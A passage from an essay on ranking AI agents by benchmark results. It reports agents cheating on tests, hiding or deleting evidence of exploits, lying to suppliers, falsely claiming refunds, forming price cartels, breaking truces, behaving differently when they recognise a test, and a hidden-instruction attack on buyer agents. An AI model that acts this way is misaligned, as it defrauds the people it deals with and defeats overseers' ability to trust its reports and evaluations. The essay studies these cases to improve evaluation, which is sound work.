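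| Model | All passes, no instruction | Honest solutions, no instruction | Honest solutions, standard warning | Honest solutions, severe warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | 15 | 12 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 | 15 | 17 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19 | 11 | 14 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 8 | 20 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 9 | 12 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 2 | 9 | 7 |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tie on passes, but Gemini leads nine to two when the cheated runs are excluded. Claude Opus 4.8 falls from joint second to eighth among the 22 models. Each model attempted each puzzle only once per condition, but both changes are larger than the difference of about four puzzles that the researchers estimate can occur by chance between two runs of the same model. Much of the ranking stays the same, and seven of the top eight models by passes are also in the top eight by honest solutions.

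Removing the cheated runs does not necessarily give the right ranking either. With the standard warning, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 20 puzzles honestly, more than any other model, though its lead over GPT-5.5 could be due to chance. It had ranked eighth because it looked up answers so often, and that rank greatly understated how many puzzles it could solve. A user who plans to forbid searching should therefore use results from tests that also forbade it, instead of subtracting cheated runs from a test that did not.

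The same problem made METR's time horizon, one of the best-known measures of AI progress, almost unusable for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same basic harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

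Evaluators can score cheated tasks in three ways, and METR tried all three on Sol. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks, solves four honestly, fails two and cheats on four. If evaluators count the cheated tasks as failures, the agent scores 40%. If they leave those tasks out, it scores four out of six, or 67%. If they count them as successes, it scores 80%.

| Treatment of cheated runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
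|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

Sol's rank depends on this choice. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours in an earlier evaluation, so Sol is either behind it or far ahead of it. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, which makes any comparison at this level uncertain.

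None of the three treatments is satisfactory. Counting cheated runs as successes gives credit for work the model did not do. Counting them as failures assumes that it could not have done the work, which was clearly untrue of Claude Opus 4.8 on many of the cybersecurity puzzles. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Instead, it used other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the general trend in AI capabilities to conclude that Sol was probably not far beyond the best existing models. OpenAI had the right to review METR's report before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

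All of these corrections depend on catching the cheating. Models do not reliably admit it, and AISI found that they often did not mention it in their written reasoning. Wang and colleagues cite a case in which Claude Mythos Preview deleted the evidence after exploiting a flaw. If evaluators remove only the cheating they detect, an agent that hides it well will rank above an equally able one that cheats openly. Mantas Mazeika, one of the researchers behind CheatBench, told Kulp in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* that agents may learn in training that evading monitors is the most efficient way to get their reward. METR similarly says that much less visible misbehaviour in future models could be a reason for more worry.

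## When the winner behaves badly

An agent can complete the whole task and still lie to a supplier or ignore a customer. Premise 5 of the argument from first place is that the score omits nothing that matters, but a score based on profit alone omits conduct.

Suppose a buyer in the bicycle market truthfully says that it has no other offer, and pays €150. Another buyer invents a rival offer of €120, gets the same bicycle for €125, and scores 25 points higher because of the lie. This isn't reward hacking, because the second buyer did get a cheaper bicycle. Someone who saw only the scores might think it was simply better at bargaining.

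### How profit rewards collusion

Competitors collude when they agree to keep prices up or divide a market. Suppose two vending machines stand side by side, and their operators pay $1.50 for each drink. A hundred customers a day buy from the cheaper machine, or split evenly if the prices are the same.

| Prices | First machine's daily profit | Second machine's daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $2.15 | $32.50 | $32.50 |
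| First charges $2.14, second $2.15 | $64 | $0 |
| Both charge $1.55 after a price war | $2.50 | $2.50 |

An agreement to charge $2.15 earns each machine 13 times as much as the price war. Either machine can then almost double its profit by secretly undercutting the other, which is the same temptation as in Axelrod's prisoner's dilemma. A profit score does not count the extra money customers pay under the agreement or the broken promise that ends it.

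Whether agents gain from collusion also depends on how organisers use the profits to rank them. If only the finishing order counts, a cartel that enriches all its members equally helps none of them, but a member can get ahead by breaking the agreement. If organisers compare bank balances between contests, joining a cartel benefits an agent, and an agent that happens to meet willing partners looks more capable than one that does not.

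### Vending-Bench 2 and its Arena

The company Andon Labs tests both temptations by having AI agents run simulated vending machines. In its main test, Vending-Bench 2, an agent starts with $500 and works alone for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates, sets prices and answers customers. Some suppliers try to exploit it, deliveries go wrong and customers ask for refunds. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that the score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, several times what any agent has earned.

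In the Arena version, each agent runs its own machine at the same location as its rivals. The agents can email one another, trade goods and send money. TechFeed, a Japanese technology digest, reports that in the July 2026 contest the agents knew their rivals were AIs but not which models, because the rivals used human pseudonyms. The agents could also report one another to management. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), management sent the same automatic reply to every report and never intervened.

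Claude Opus 4.6 became known for its results on this test in early 2026. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* gives its average solo balance as just over $8,000, compared with just under $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro. The model also told customers it had paid refunds when it had not. Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models, reports that the model got a 40% discount by falsely telling a supplier that it ordered from no one else. In the Arena, it persuaded all three rivals to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. It also steered rivals towards expensive suppliers and denied this months later.

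GPT-5.5 then made more money in the Arena than Claude Opus 4.7, which led the solo test at the time. Opus 4.7 invented rival quotes when negotiating with suppliers and paid none of the hundreds of refunds that customers requested. GPT-5.5 quoted real prices and paid every refund. Andon Labs described its win as free of misconduct, but also reported that the model had taken part in price cartels.

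Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors but earned less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found less price-fixing than in the earlier models and none of their deception or power-seeking. Opus 4.8 finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in the Arena.

Many of Opus 4.8's losses had causes other than honesty. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, often left its machine mostly empty, and kept its Coke prices high after sales had stopped. It did much better with a lower reasoning setting, perhaps because long reasoning filled its memory and forced it to summarise its history more often. Honesty may have contributed to the higher prices it paid suppliers. Opus 4.7 got suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, and the quotes Opus 4.7 invented could explain part of that gap.

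Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson offers another explanation in his talk *Vending-Bench* (2026). He says Anthropic had removed a part of the model's training meant to develop business skills. If that training had also encouraged ruthless tactics, removing it would have lowered the score and improved the conduct, without one causing the other.

Claude Fable 5 behaved worse but ranked low, finishing behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in five Arena runs. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 started all the price collusion in those runs. Opus 4.8 accepted its invitations to collude, and GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 also lied to a supplier about a cheaper competitor and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock.

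Because five runs is a small sample, Andon Labs ran 24 more in other business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of its 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. This evidence of a difference is suggestive but not strong, since a gap at least this large would occur about 10% of the time if the two models were equally likely to form a cartel. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude. The number of emails doesn't explain the whole difference, because Fable 5 still proposed or discussed coordination at more than twice Opus 4.8's rate after allowing for it.

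### Opus 5 and the confused balances

In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 competed in the Arena against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to TechFeed, Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for a drink that cost $1.50, then charged $2.14. Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation and matched the lower price. Sol then asked the management to punish Opus 5. Opus 5 later offered to end the price war while planning to keep undercutting its rivals on the most profitable products. It rejected one proposed minimum price because agreeing to it might break US competition law, but it also proposed that the agents divide the products among themselves, which can break the same law.

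Several press reports say Opus 5 won with $11,182. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives this as Opus 5's average balance in the three-way contest, and TechRepublic also presents it as a competitive result. But TechRepublic adds that Sol won the Arena, which can't be true if Opus 5 had the highest balance.

TechFeed resolves the contradiction by reporting the solo and Arena results separately. It says Opus 5 averaged $11,181.87 over five solo runs, and it gives Arena balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. Opus 5 therefore holds the solo record, but Sol appears to have won the Arena by about $400. Because TechFeed is a secondary source and the gap is small, Sol's lead over Opus 5 is less certain than Kimi K3's last place.

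| Contest | Agent | Place by money | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Ahead | Paid all refunds, quoted real prices, joined price cartels |
| | Opus 4.7 | Behind | Paid no refunds, invented quotes |
| June, five runs | GPT-5.5 | Ahead of Fable 5 | Never accepted collusion |
| | Opus 4.8 | Ahead of Fable 5 | Accepted collusion |
| | Fable 5 | Last | Started all the collusion |
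| July, six runs | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1st | Broke 2 truces, paid $655 in refunds |
| | Opus 5 | 2nd | Broke 11 truces, paid $8.54 in refunds |
| | Kimi K3 | 3rd | Broke 1 truce |

The agent with the worst reported conduct won none of these contests, so an agent evidently does not have to behave worst to earn the most. But good conduct did not guarantee a high rank, since Kimi K3 broke the fewest truces and came last.

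Refunds barely affected the July result. If both refund totals cover all six runs, Sol paid about $109 in refunds per run and Opus 5 about $1.40. Matching Sol would have cost Opus 5 roughly 1.5% of its balance. That amount is too small to be much evidence of which model is better at business, but a refund would matter to a customer with a faulty product.

The number of broken truces is harder to interpret. It shows that other agents could not rely on Opus 5's word, which matters to anyone who would trade with it. But at least some of the truces were agreements to stop cutting prices. Breaking such an agreement betrays a rival but lowers prices for customers, while an agent that keeps it has a clean record and overcharges them. Anyone who ranks agents by conduct therefore has to specify whose interests the ranking covers.

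A ranking by behavior depends on the scenario, just as a ranking by performance does. According to TechFeed, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models in the company's own tests. This is compatible with the Arena result because the Arena adds a profit goal, rivals and weak supervision.

### The dispute over what the misconduct means

Andon Labs told agents to "do whatever it takes" to maximise their bank balance. *Andon Labs*, a web page about the company's work for Anthropic, quotes an Arena prompt for Claude Mythos Preview that also threatened less profitable agents with shutdown. Defenders of the models argue that an agent given such instructions may reasonably treat ruthless tactics as part of the game. People lie when playing Diplomacy without being dishonest in the rest of their lives, and no real customer loses money in a simulation. Fable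 5 reasoned similarly when it considered skipping a payment to a customer because the customer was simulated.

Critics reply that Diplomacy players have all agreed to a game of deception, but nobody told the vending agents that lying was allowed. Many people would refuse to cheat suppliers even in a simulation that judged them only on earnings. An agent also can't always tell a game from reality, so if it may lie whenever a situation seems artificial, it could end up deceiving real people. Petersson accepts that simulation awareness is a serious limitation of the results. But he points out that the test never instructs agents to commit fraud or collude. It only makes fraud and collusion profitable, as they often are in real business.

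The critics are right that the task did not force an agent to cheat suppliers and customers, since GPT-5.5 paid refunds and quoted real prices while Opus 4.7 did neither. Fable 5 also refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it, so it evidently did not treat everything as permitted in a simulation. Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5's limits depended more on how easy an act was to detect than on how much harm it would do.

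The agents' written reasoning partly supports this concern. When Opus 4.8 declined to collude, it seemed to do so mainly to avoid punishment by the simulation. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given ethical reasons. Both models look equally honest in a record of their actions, but a model that is honest to avoid punishment may stop being honest when nobody is checking.

The defenders have a stronger case about what the results predict, because most companies would not tell an agent to do whatever it takes, and explicit rules can improve conduct. TechRepublic cites the Manager Coercion Benchmark, a test of AI agents that manage other agents, in which a clear instruction not to coerce anyone reduced the worst behaviour in all the models tested. Rerunning the Arena with a rule to be honest and obey the law would show how much of the misconduct came from the prompt. Until then, the Arena is best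 read as evidence of what these agents do with a bare profit target and little supervision, conditions a careless company could easily create.

### Competition as a cause

The Arena cannot show whether competition made the agents behave worse, because Opus 4.6 also lied when it worked alone. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested this more directly. They trained language models to win over simulated audiences with sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. The models learned from which versions the audience preferred, and El and Zou then compared the trained models with the originals.

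| Task | Gain in success | Rise in misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation |

The increases are relative, so disinformation on social media nearly tripled. The researchers had told the models to stay truthful, which makes it harder to blame the prompt here than in Vending-Bench. They also compared each model with its earlier self, so the result can't be explained by the more successful models having been different from the start. However, the experiment does not separate the effect of having a rival from the effect of learning what pleases an audience. A model trained to please people might also learn to exaggerate without a competitor.

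Whether deception raises an agent's profit depends on the agents it deals with. In Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, Bansal and colleagues had some businesses' agents use false credentials, claims of popularity or hidden instructions meant to take control of the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted them all. When faced with the hidden instructions, GPT-4o and two small open-weight models sent all their payments to the manipulative businesses. The same dishonest seller could therefore lead a profit ranking among GPT-4o customers and gain nothing from its dishonesty among Claude Sonnet 4 customers.

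Profit can be a misleading measure even when nobody lies. The customers' agents favored the first proposal they received, which rewarded fast businesses over those with better offers. Part of the winner's score would come from a weakness in its counterparts, as with the manipulative entries in MIT's negotiation contest.

### Three ways to count conduct

An organiser can subtract a penalty for each violation, disqualify agents that exceed a limit, or publish a separate ranking for conduct. Suppose three agents have these averages per run:

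| Agent | Profit | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Ruthless | $1,000 | 6 |
| Flexible | $900 | 2 |
| Strict | $700 | 0 |

With a penalty, the score is

adjusted score = profit − penalty × number of violations

The method and the size of the penalty or limit decide who wins.

| Method | Winner |
|---|---|
| Profit alone | Ruthless, $1,000 |
| Penalty of $10 | Ruthless, $940 |
| Penalty of $50 | Flexible, $800 |
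| Penalty of $150 | Strict, $700 |
| Limit of two violations | Flexible |
| Limit of zero violations | Strict |
| Separate rankings | Ruthless on profit, Strict on conduct |

Flexible overtakes Ruthless when the penalty exceeds $25, and Strict overtakes Flexible when it exceeds $100. A penalty works well when the harm has a clear price. For example, an organiser could subtract unpaid refunds from the final balance, since that money belongs to the customers. A penalty works badly for fraud, because a fraud that earns more than the penalty would still raise the score.

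The July Arena shows how large a penalty may have to be. Opus 5 earned about $3,800 more per run than Kimi K3 and broke ten more truces over six runs, or about 1.7 more per run. Kimi K3 would overtake Opus 5 only if each broken truce cost more than about $2,280. A limit of two broken truces across all runs would disqualify Opus 5. Sol would stay first under either method.

A limit suits acts that no profit can excuse, but chance can decide which agents pass. An agent that commits fraud in 5% of its runs has a 77% chance of completing five runs without fraud, and a 54% chance of completing twelve. Organisers would therefore need to run each agent many times. They would also need to run every agent the same number of times, because more runs would make an agent more likely to fail.

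Separate rankings keep all the information and let users decide what matters to them, but they also make it easy to overlook a good compromise. Flexible comes second in both rankings, although it is the best choice for anyone who thinks a violation costs between $25 and $100. Publishing the profit and violation figures, as in the first table, would let each user make that calculation.

Any of these methods can favour an agent that avoids contact with others. An agent that never emails its rivals cannot form a cartel with them, and one that makes no sales receives no refund requests. Dividing violations by the number of opportunities helps, as in Andon Labs' comparison of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. However, an agent that seeks out more opportunities may still do more harm in total.

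Organisers must also decide whether to tell the agents how conduct will affect their scores. An agent told about a penalty may behave well only to protect its score, as Opus 4.8 seemed to do when it worried about punishment. That result would be useful to a company that monitors its agents closely and can enforce its rules. A company that plans to leave an agent largely unsupervised would learn more from a contest that records violations without announcing a penalty.

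## Whether behaviour repeats and carries over to real use

Premise 6 of the argument from first place is that an agent's behaviour repeats from one run to the next and outside the test. An agent is reliable if it behaves the same way over repeated runs, after small changes in the setting, and in real use. The haggler from the bicycle market would be unreliable if it got the low price on Monday but accepted €150 on Tuesday, misread prices listed in dollars, or treated real sellers differently from simulated ones.

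### Success on every run

In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. A language model plays the customer, and the scorer checks whether the agent leaves the database in the one correct state and tells the customer what they need to know. A real shop receives the same kind of request many times, so the researchers proposed pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. The older measure, pass@k, is the chance of at least one success in k attempts.

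Suppose agent A succeeds 90% of the time on every task, while agent B always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and never on the rest.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one run | 90% | 80% |
| Success on both of 2 runs | 81% | 80% |
| Success on all of 3 runs | 73% | 80% |
| Success on all of 8 runs | 43% | 80% |
| At least one success in 8 runs | almost 100% | 80% |

A leads on one run and B leads from three runs onward, but B still fails more often overall. If a thousand customers each bring a different request, A fails about 100 of them and B about 200. B is the better choice if one failure in a series spoils the whole series, or if the company can find out which tasks B cannot do and give those to people. A is the better choice for a programmer who can test each attempt and discard the failures.

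To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task n times, count the successes c, and calculate

pass^k for one task = (ways to choose k of the c successes) / (ways to choose k of the n runs)

If an agent succeeds in four of five runs, 6 of the 10 possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so the estimated chance of succeeding in both of two runs is 60%. Squaring the observed 80% success rate would give 64%, but this method overestimates the chance on average.

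GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, solved about 61% of the shop tasks in a single run and about 25% in all eight runs. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have solved only 0.61^8, or about 2%, in all eight. The model must therefore have solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely, so it was a mixture of A and B.

Pass^k combines ability with consistency. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure consistency separately:

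consistency on one task = (2 × success rate − 1)²

This consistency score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Agent A scores 0.64 and agent B scores 1. An agent that fails every task also scores 1, so the score alone is not enough to choose an agent.

### How much current agents vary

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of web research and other office work, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The researchers left out the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in them. Their overall reliability score also covers how well an agent copes with changed conditions and whether its stated confidence matches its results. Over 24 months, this score improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on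 GAIA, while accuracy rose faster.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways. The result may also be partly due to weak models failing the same tasks every time, which this measure counts as consistency.

*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) reached a different result with agents that trace faults to their causes. It compared a weaker model, Luna, with a stronger one, Sol, over three runs. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher with Sol, but the share solved in some runs and not in others was 7–8%, compared with 32–36% for Luna. The stronger model was mainly more consistent. This may not hold for harder tasks, because Sol solved more than 80% of the cases in every run of the two agents reported in detail, which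 left few cases on which its results could vary.

The same experiment shows how one run can produce the wrong ranking. Luna solved 62%, 69% and 76% of the cases in its three runs in the Codex harness, and between 66% and 71% in a harness for querying databases, so either harness could have come first on a single run. With Sol, the lowest Codex result was above the highest result of the other harness, so Codex would have come first on any single run.

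Consistency also depends on the type of task. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) sorts multi-stage analytical tasks into groups labelled go, divert and stop. GLM-5.3-Flash was steadier on the go tasks than on the stop tasks, while Claude Sonnet 5 was steadier on the stop tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved each stop task either in all three attempts or in none. On the divert tasks, 11 of 13 agents had no task where they got every decision right in all three attempts. Their failures recurred, so more attempts would not have helped much.

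A stable average score can hide results that vary from run to run on individual tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) ran the same coding agent, built on the mid-range model GLM-5.1, through its test five times. The overall score averaged 67.3 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.9. But of the 32 scenarios, the agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16.

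Average scores vary more between runs on some benchmarks than on others. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two harnesses. Single-run scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was used, and the standard deviation was above 1.5 points even when the models were set to choose the most likely words. If two agents' scores vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the gap between them has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. A two-point lead on one run is therefore weak evidence. Averaging five runs per agent would reduce the gap's standard deviation to about 0.9 points.

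Running each task more times removes only part of the uncertainty in an agent's score. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates variation in the agent's behaviour from uncertainty about the benchmark's estimate. On a benchmark of 26 tasks, agent A's score has a standard error of 5.9 points after one run of each task and 2.6 points after five. Agent B's results never change between runs, but its score still depends on how many of the 26 tasks it can do. If the tasks are a random sample, B's standard error is 7.8 points after any number of runs, and only adding tasks would reduce it.

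Organisers sometimes publish an agent's best run, which favours agents whose results vary. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), an Opus model and a Qwen model both reached 0.80 in their best run on the same office-software task, but Qwen could not repeat its result. Results varied most on tasks that used several applications, where an early choice, such as which application to open, could change the rest of the run.

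Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, tested five agents on 108 professional tasks. Depending on the agent, 18% to 46% of tasks changed band (pass, partial or fail) over five runs. The researchers also checked whether each recorded pass could be reproduced by the benchmark's own scorer, came from traceable work and matched what the agent claimed. Only 19 of 84 passes met all four conditions, including stability. This probably underestimates real successes, because a pass also fails the check if the scorer cannot be rerun offline. On a second benchmark, Terminal-Bench, 42% of 180 passes met all the conditions, and the rest failed mainly because their results were unstable.

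### Small changes and the harness

Rabanser and colleagues also tested agents with reworded instructions, reordered and renamed data fields, and tools that failed 20% of the time. Most models handled the faulty tools and changed data formats well. Rewording caused more trouble, and how much varied greatly between models. An agent that ranks first with the organisers' wording, such as "cancel my subscription", may therefore do worse when a customer writes "end my plan".

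Switching the harness is a larger change. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs. On a web browsing test, Claude models did better in the BrowserUse harness, while OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct. An organiser who used only one harness would have unintentionally favoured one company.

Kapoor and colleagues also compared harnesses built for one benchmark with a general one. With the same models, the specialised harness did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on a test of reproducing research and in 11 of 12 on a set of coding tasks. The general harness was cheaper in 20 of those 24 comparisons. A company that plans to use one general agent for many jobs should therefore expect weaker performance than the specialised harnesses achieved.

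The researchers excluded one of their harnesses after finding that it contained examples from the benchmark. They found the leak only by using a language model to search the agents' records. The search also found agents that booked flights with the wrong credit card. If scoring checks only success, an agent that makes such a booking gets the same zero as one that declines to answer, although a customer would much prefer the agent that declines.

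In September 2026, the gap between harnesses was much larger for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that agents must work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter uses features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations.

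| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, came from different effort settings, but the gap is just as clear within each row. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The adapter also cost less at every setting.

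Many news reports, including TNW's by its own admission, compared Astra's score of 99.9% with 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. Astra is still far ahead, but comparing scores from different harnesses exaggerates its lead.

In July, OpenAI complained that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out each game again from a partial record. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness kept its reasoning and summarised old material. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI compared the 38.3% with 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. But Opus 5's score came from ARC Prize's official test, where Sol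 had scored 7.8%. Sol did better on the public games even in the official harness, so the two scores differ in both games and harness and cannot show which model is better.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general settings that are available to all users and were not developed for the benchmark, if the developer reports them and the cost. He rejects harnesses made to solve the benchmark. This distinction is sensible, but it leaves buyers with two legitimate rankings. The Standard harness compares models under equal conditions. The adapter is more useful to a buyer who will use the model with its developer's features, as long as every rival is also tested with its own developer's features.

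### Recognising a test

Changes in wording or software affect an agent's behaviour whether or not it detects that it is in a test. An agent's judgement that it is being tested, called test recognition, can also change its behaviour, even when the task stays the same.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, showed them to each model, and asked questions such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally. They scored each model by AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest, and within each company's family the newest model did best. Li and colleagues report that Needham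 and colleagues (2025) found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for records of agents at work.

These rankings have the same weaknesses as others. Questions that work well for one model can work poorly for another, so Li and colleagues chose a separate set for each model. All the models rated records of real conversations with Claude models as more like real use than those with GPT or Gemini models, and the difference was large enough to change the ranking.

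The scores also do not measure how often an agent suspects a test while it works, because the models here read records and answered a direct question. A model that can recognise a test when asked may never consider the possibility during a task.

Written reasoning gives more direct evidence that models recognise tests. According to Li and colleagues, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. Anthropic's system card (a safety report published with a model) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. These rates are lower limits on how often the models recognised a test, because a model may do so without writing it down.

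Researchers can also examine the internal activity of open-weight models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on this activity in six models, and each could separate test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. But the two sets of prompts may also differ in style or subject, so a classifier can separate them even if nothing in the model represents whether it is being tested.

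### When recognition changes the ranking

Recognition distorts a ranking only if agents act on it. The measured rate of misconduct is then

measured rate = share of tests suspected × rate in suspected tests + share not suspected × rate in real cases

Suppose one agent misbehaves in 10% of real cases and unsuspected tests, but in only 1% of the tests it suspects. If it suspects 80% of tests, its measured rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%, or 2.8%. Another agent misbehaves 4% of the time everywhere. A third is less careful when it suspects a simulation, and misbehaves in 6% of suspected tests but 2% of real cases.

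| Agent | Rate in real cases | Rate in suspected tests | Share of tests suspected | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better when tested | 10% | 1% | 80% | 2.8% |
| Same everywhere | 4% | 4% | any | 4% |
| Worse when tested | 2% | 6% | 80% | 5.2% |

The test reverses the correct ranking of the three agents. The first agent outranks the second whenever it suspects it is being tested in more than two thirds of the tests. In this example, agents never mistake real cases for tests. If the first agent did so in 30% of real cases, its rate in real use would fall to 7.3%, which is still worse than the second agent's 4%.

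Li and colleagues note that an agent may behave better or worse in tests than in real use, so a user can't correct for this by assuming that every agent behaves better in tests. The vending-machine simulations provide an example of worse behaviour, in which Claude Fable 5 considered skipping a payment because the customer wasn't real. But that belief doesn't explain all its misconduct. Andon Labs reports that Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and later in the same run considered presenting it as "market stabilization".

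To find out whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, researchers have to vary the model's belief that it is being tested and keep the task the same. One method is steering, in which researchers find a pattern in the model's internal activity that differs between tests and real use, then strengthen or weaken it while the model works. Li and colleagues cite three studies, including Anthropic's work on its own models, in which steering changed behaviour relevant to safety. This is stronger evidence than a remark about testing in the model's reasoning, which might have no effect on what the model does next. But steering can disturb other parts of the model's processing, so researchers need to compare its effects with those of equally strong changes unrelated to tests.

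Recognising a test can also affect an agent's ability scores. The agent may deliberately underperform, or it may search for the answers because it realises they exist somewhere. Anthropic linked this problem to BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, in a post on evaluation awareness. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports 11 unintended solutions by a team of agents. When Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran those problems, the agents still solved eight, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. The cases Anthropic detected could therefore hardly have changed a ranking. Recognition may explain only some of the 11, since an agent can come across a leaked answer without suspecting a test.

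### From simulation to real use

Even an agent that never thinks about tests may behave differently in real use, because the conditions differ. Rabanser and colleagues mention that Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and that OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. These incidents show that serious failures happen, but they don't provide a failure rate to compare with a test score.

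The model in use may not be the one that was tested. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model without changing its name or telling customers, and that resellers may serve versions that use less precise numbers to save computing power. A score may therefore describe a version that is no longer available a few months later.

Project Vend comes closer to a direct comparison. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked the model into giving discounts. A simulation can include customers who bargain only if its designers think of them, and real customers will keep trying things the designers didn't anticipate.

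One shop can't show whether a simulated ranking carries over to real use. A model might earn less in the shop than in the simulation because real trade is harder for every model, in which case the ranking would stay the same. To test the ranking, researchers would need to run several agents in both settings with the same harness and instructions. Two agents would finish in the same order half the time by chance, while four would do so only once in 24. Such an experiment would be slow, and part of the burden would fall on the customers of the worse agents.

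## Benchmarks designed to withstand adaptation

Organisers can try to prevent adaptation, for example by hiding the tasks or revealing less about the scores. Or they can allow it and design the scoring so that developers and agents gain only by getting better at the task. An organiser who wants agents to learn cannot rely on prevention alone, because that would also prevent improvement.

### Making improvement the best way to score

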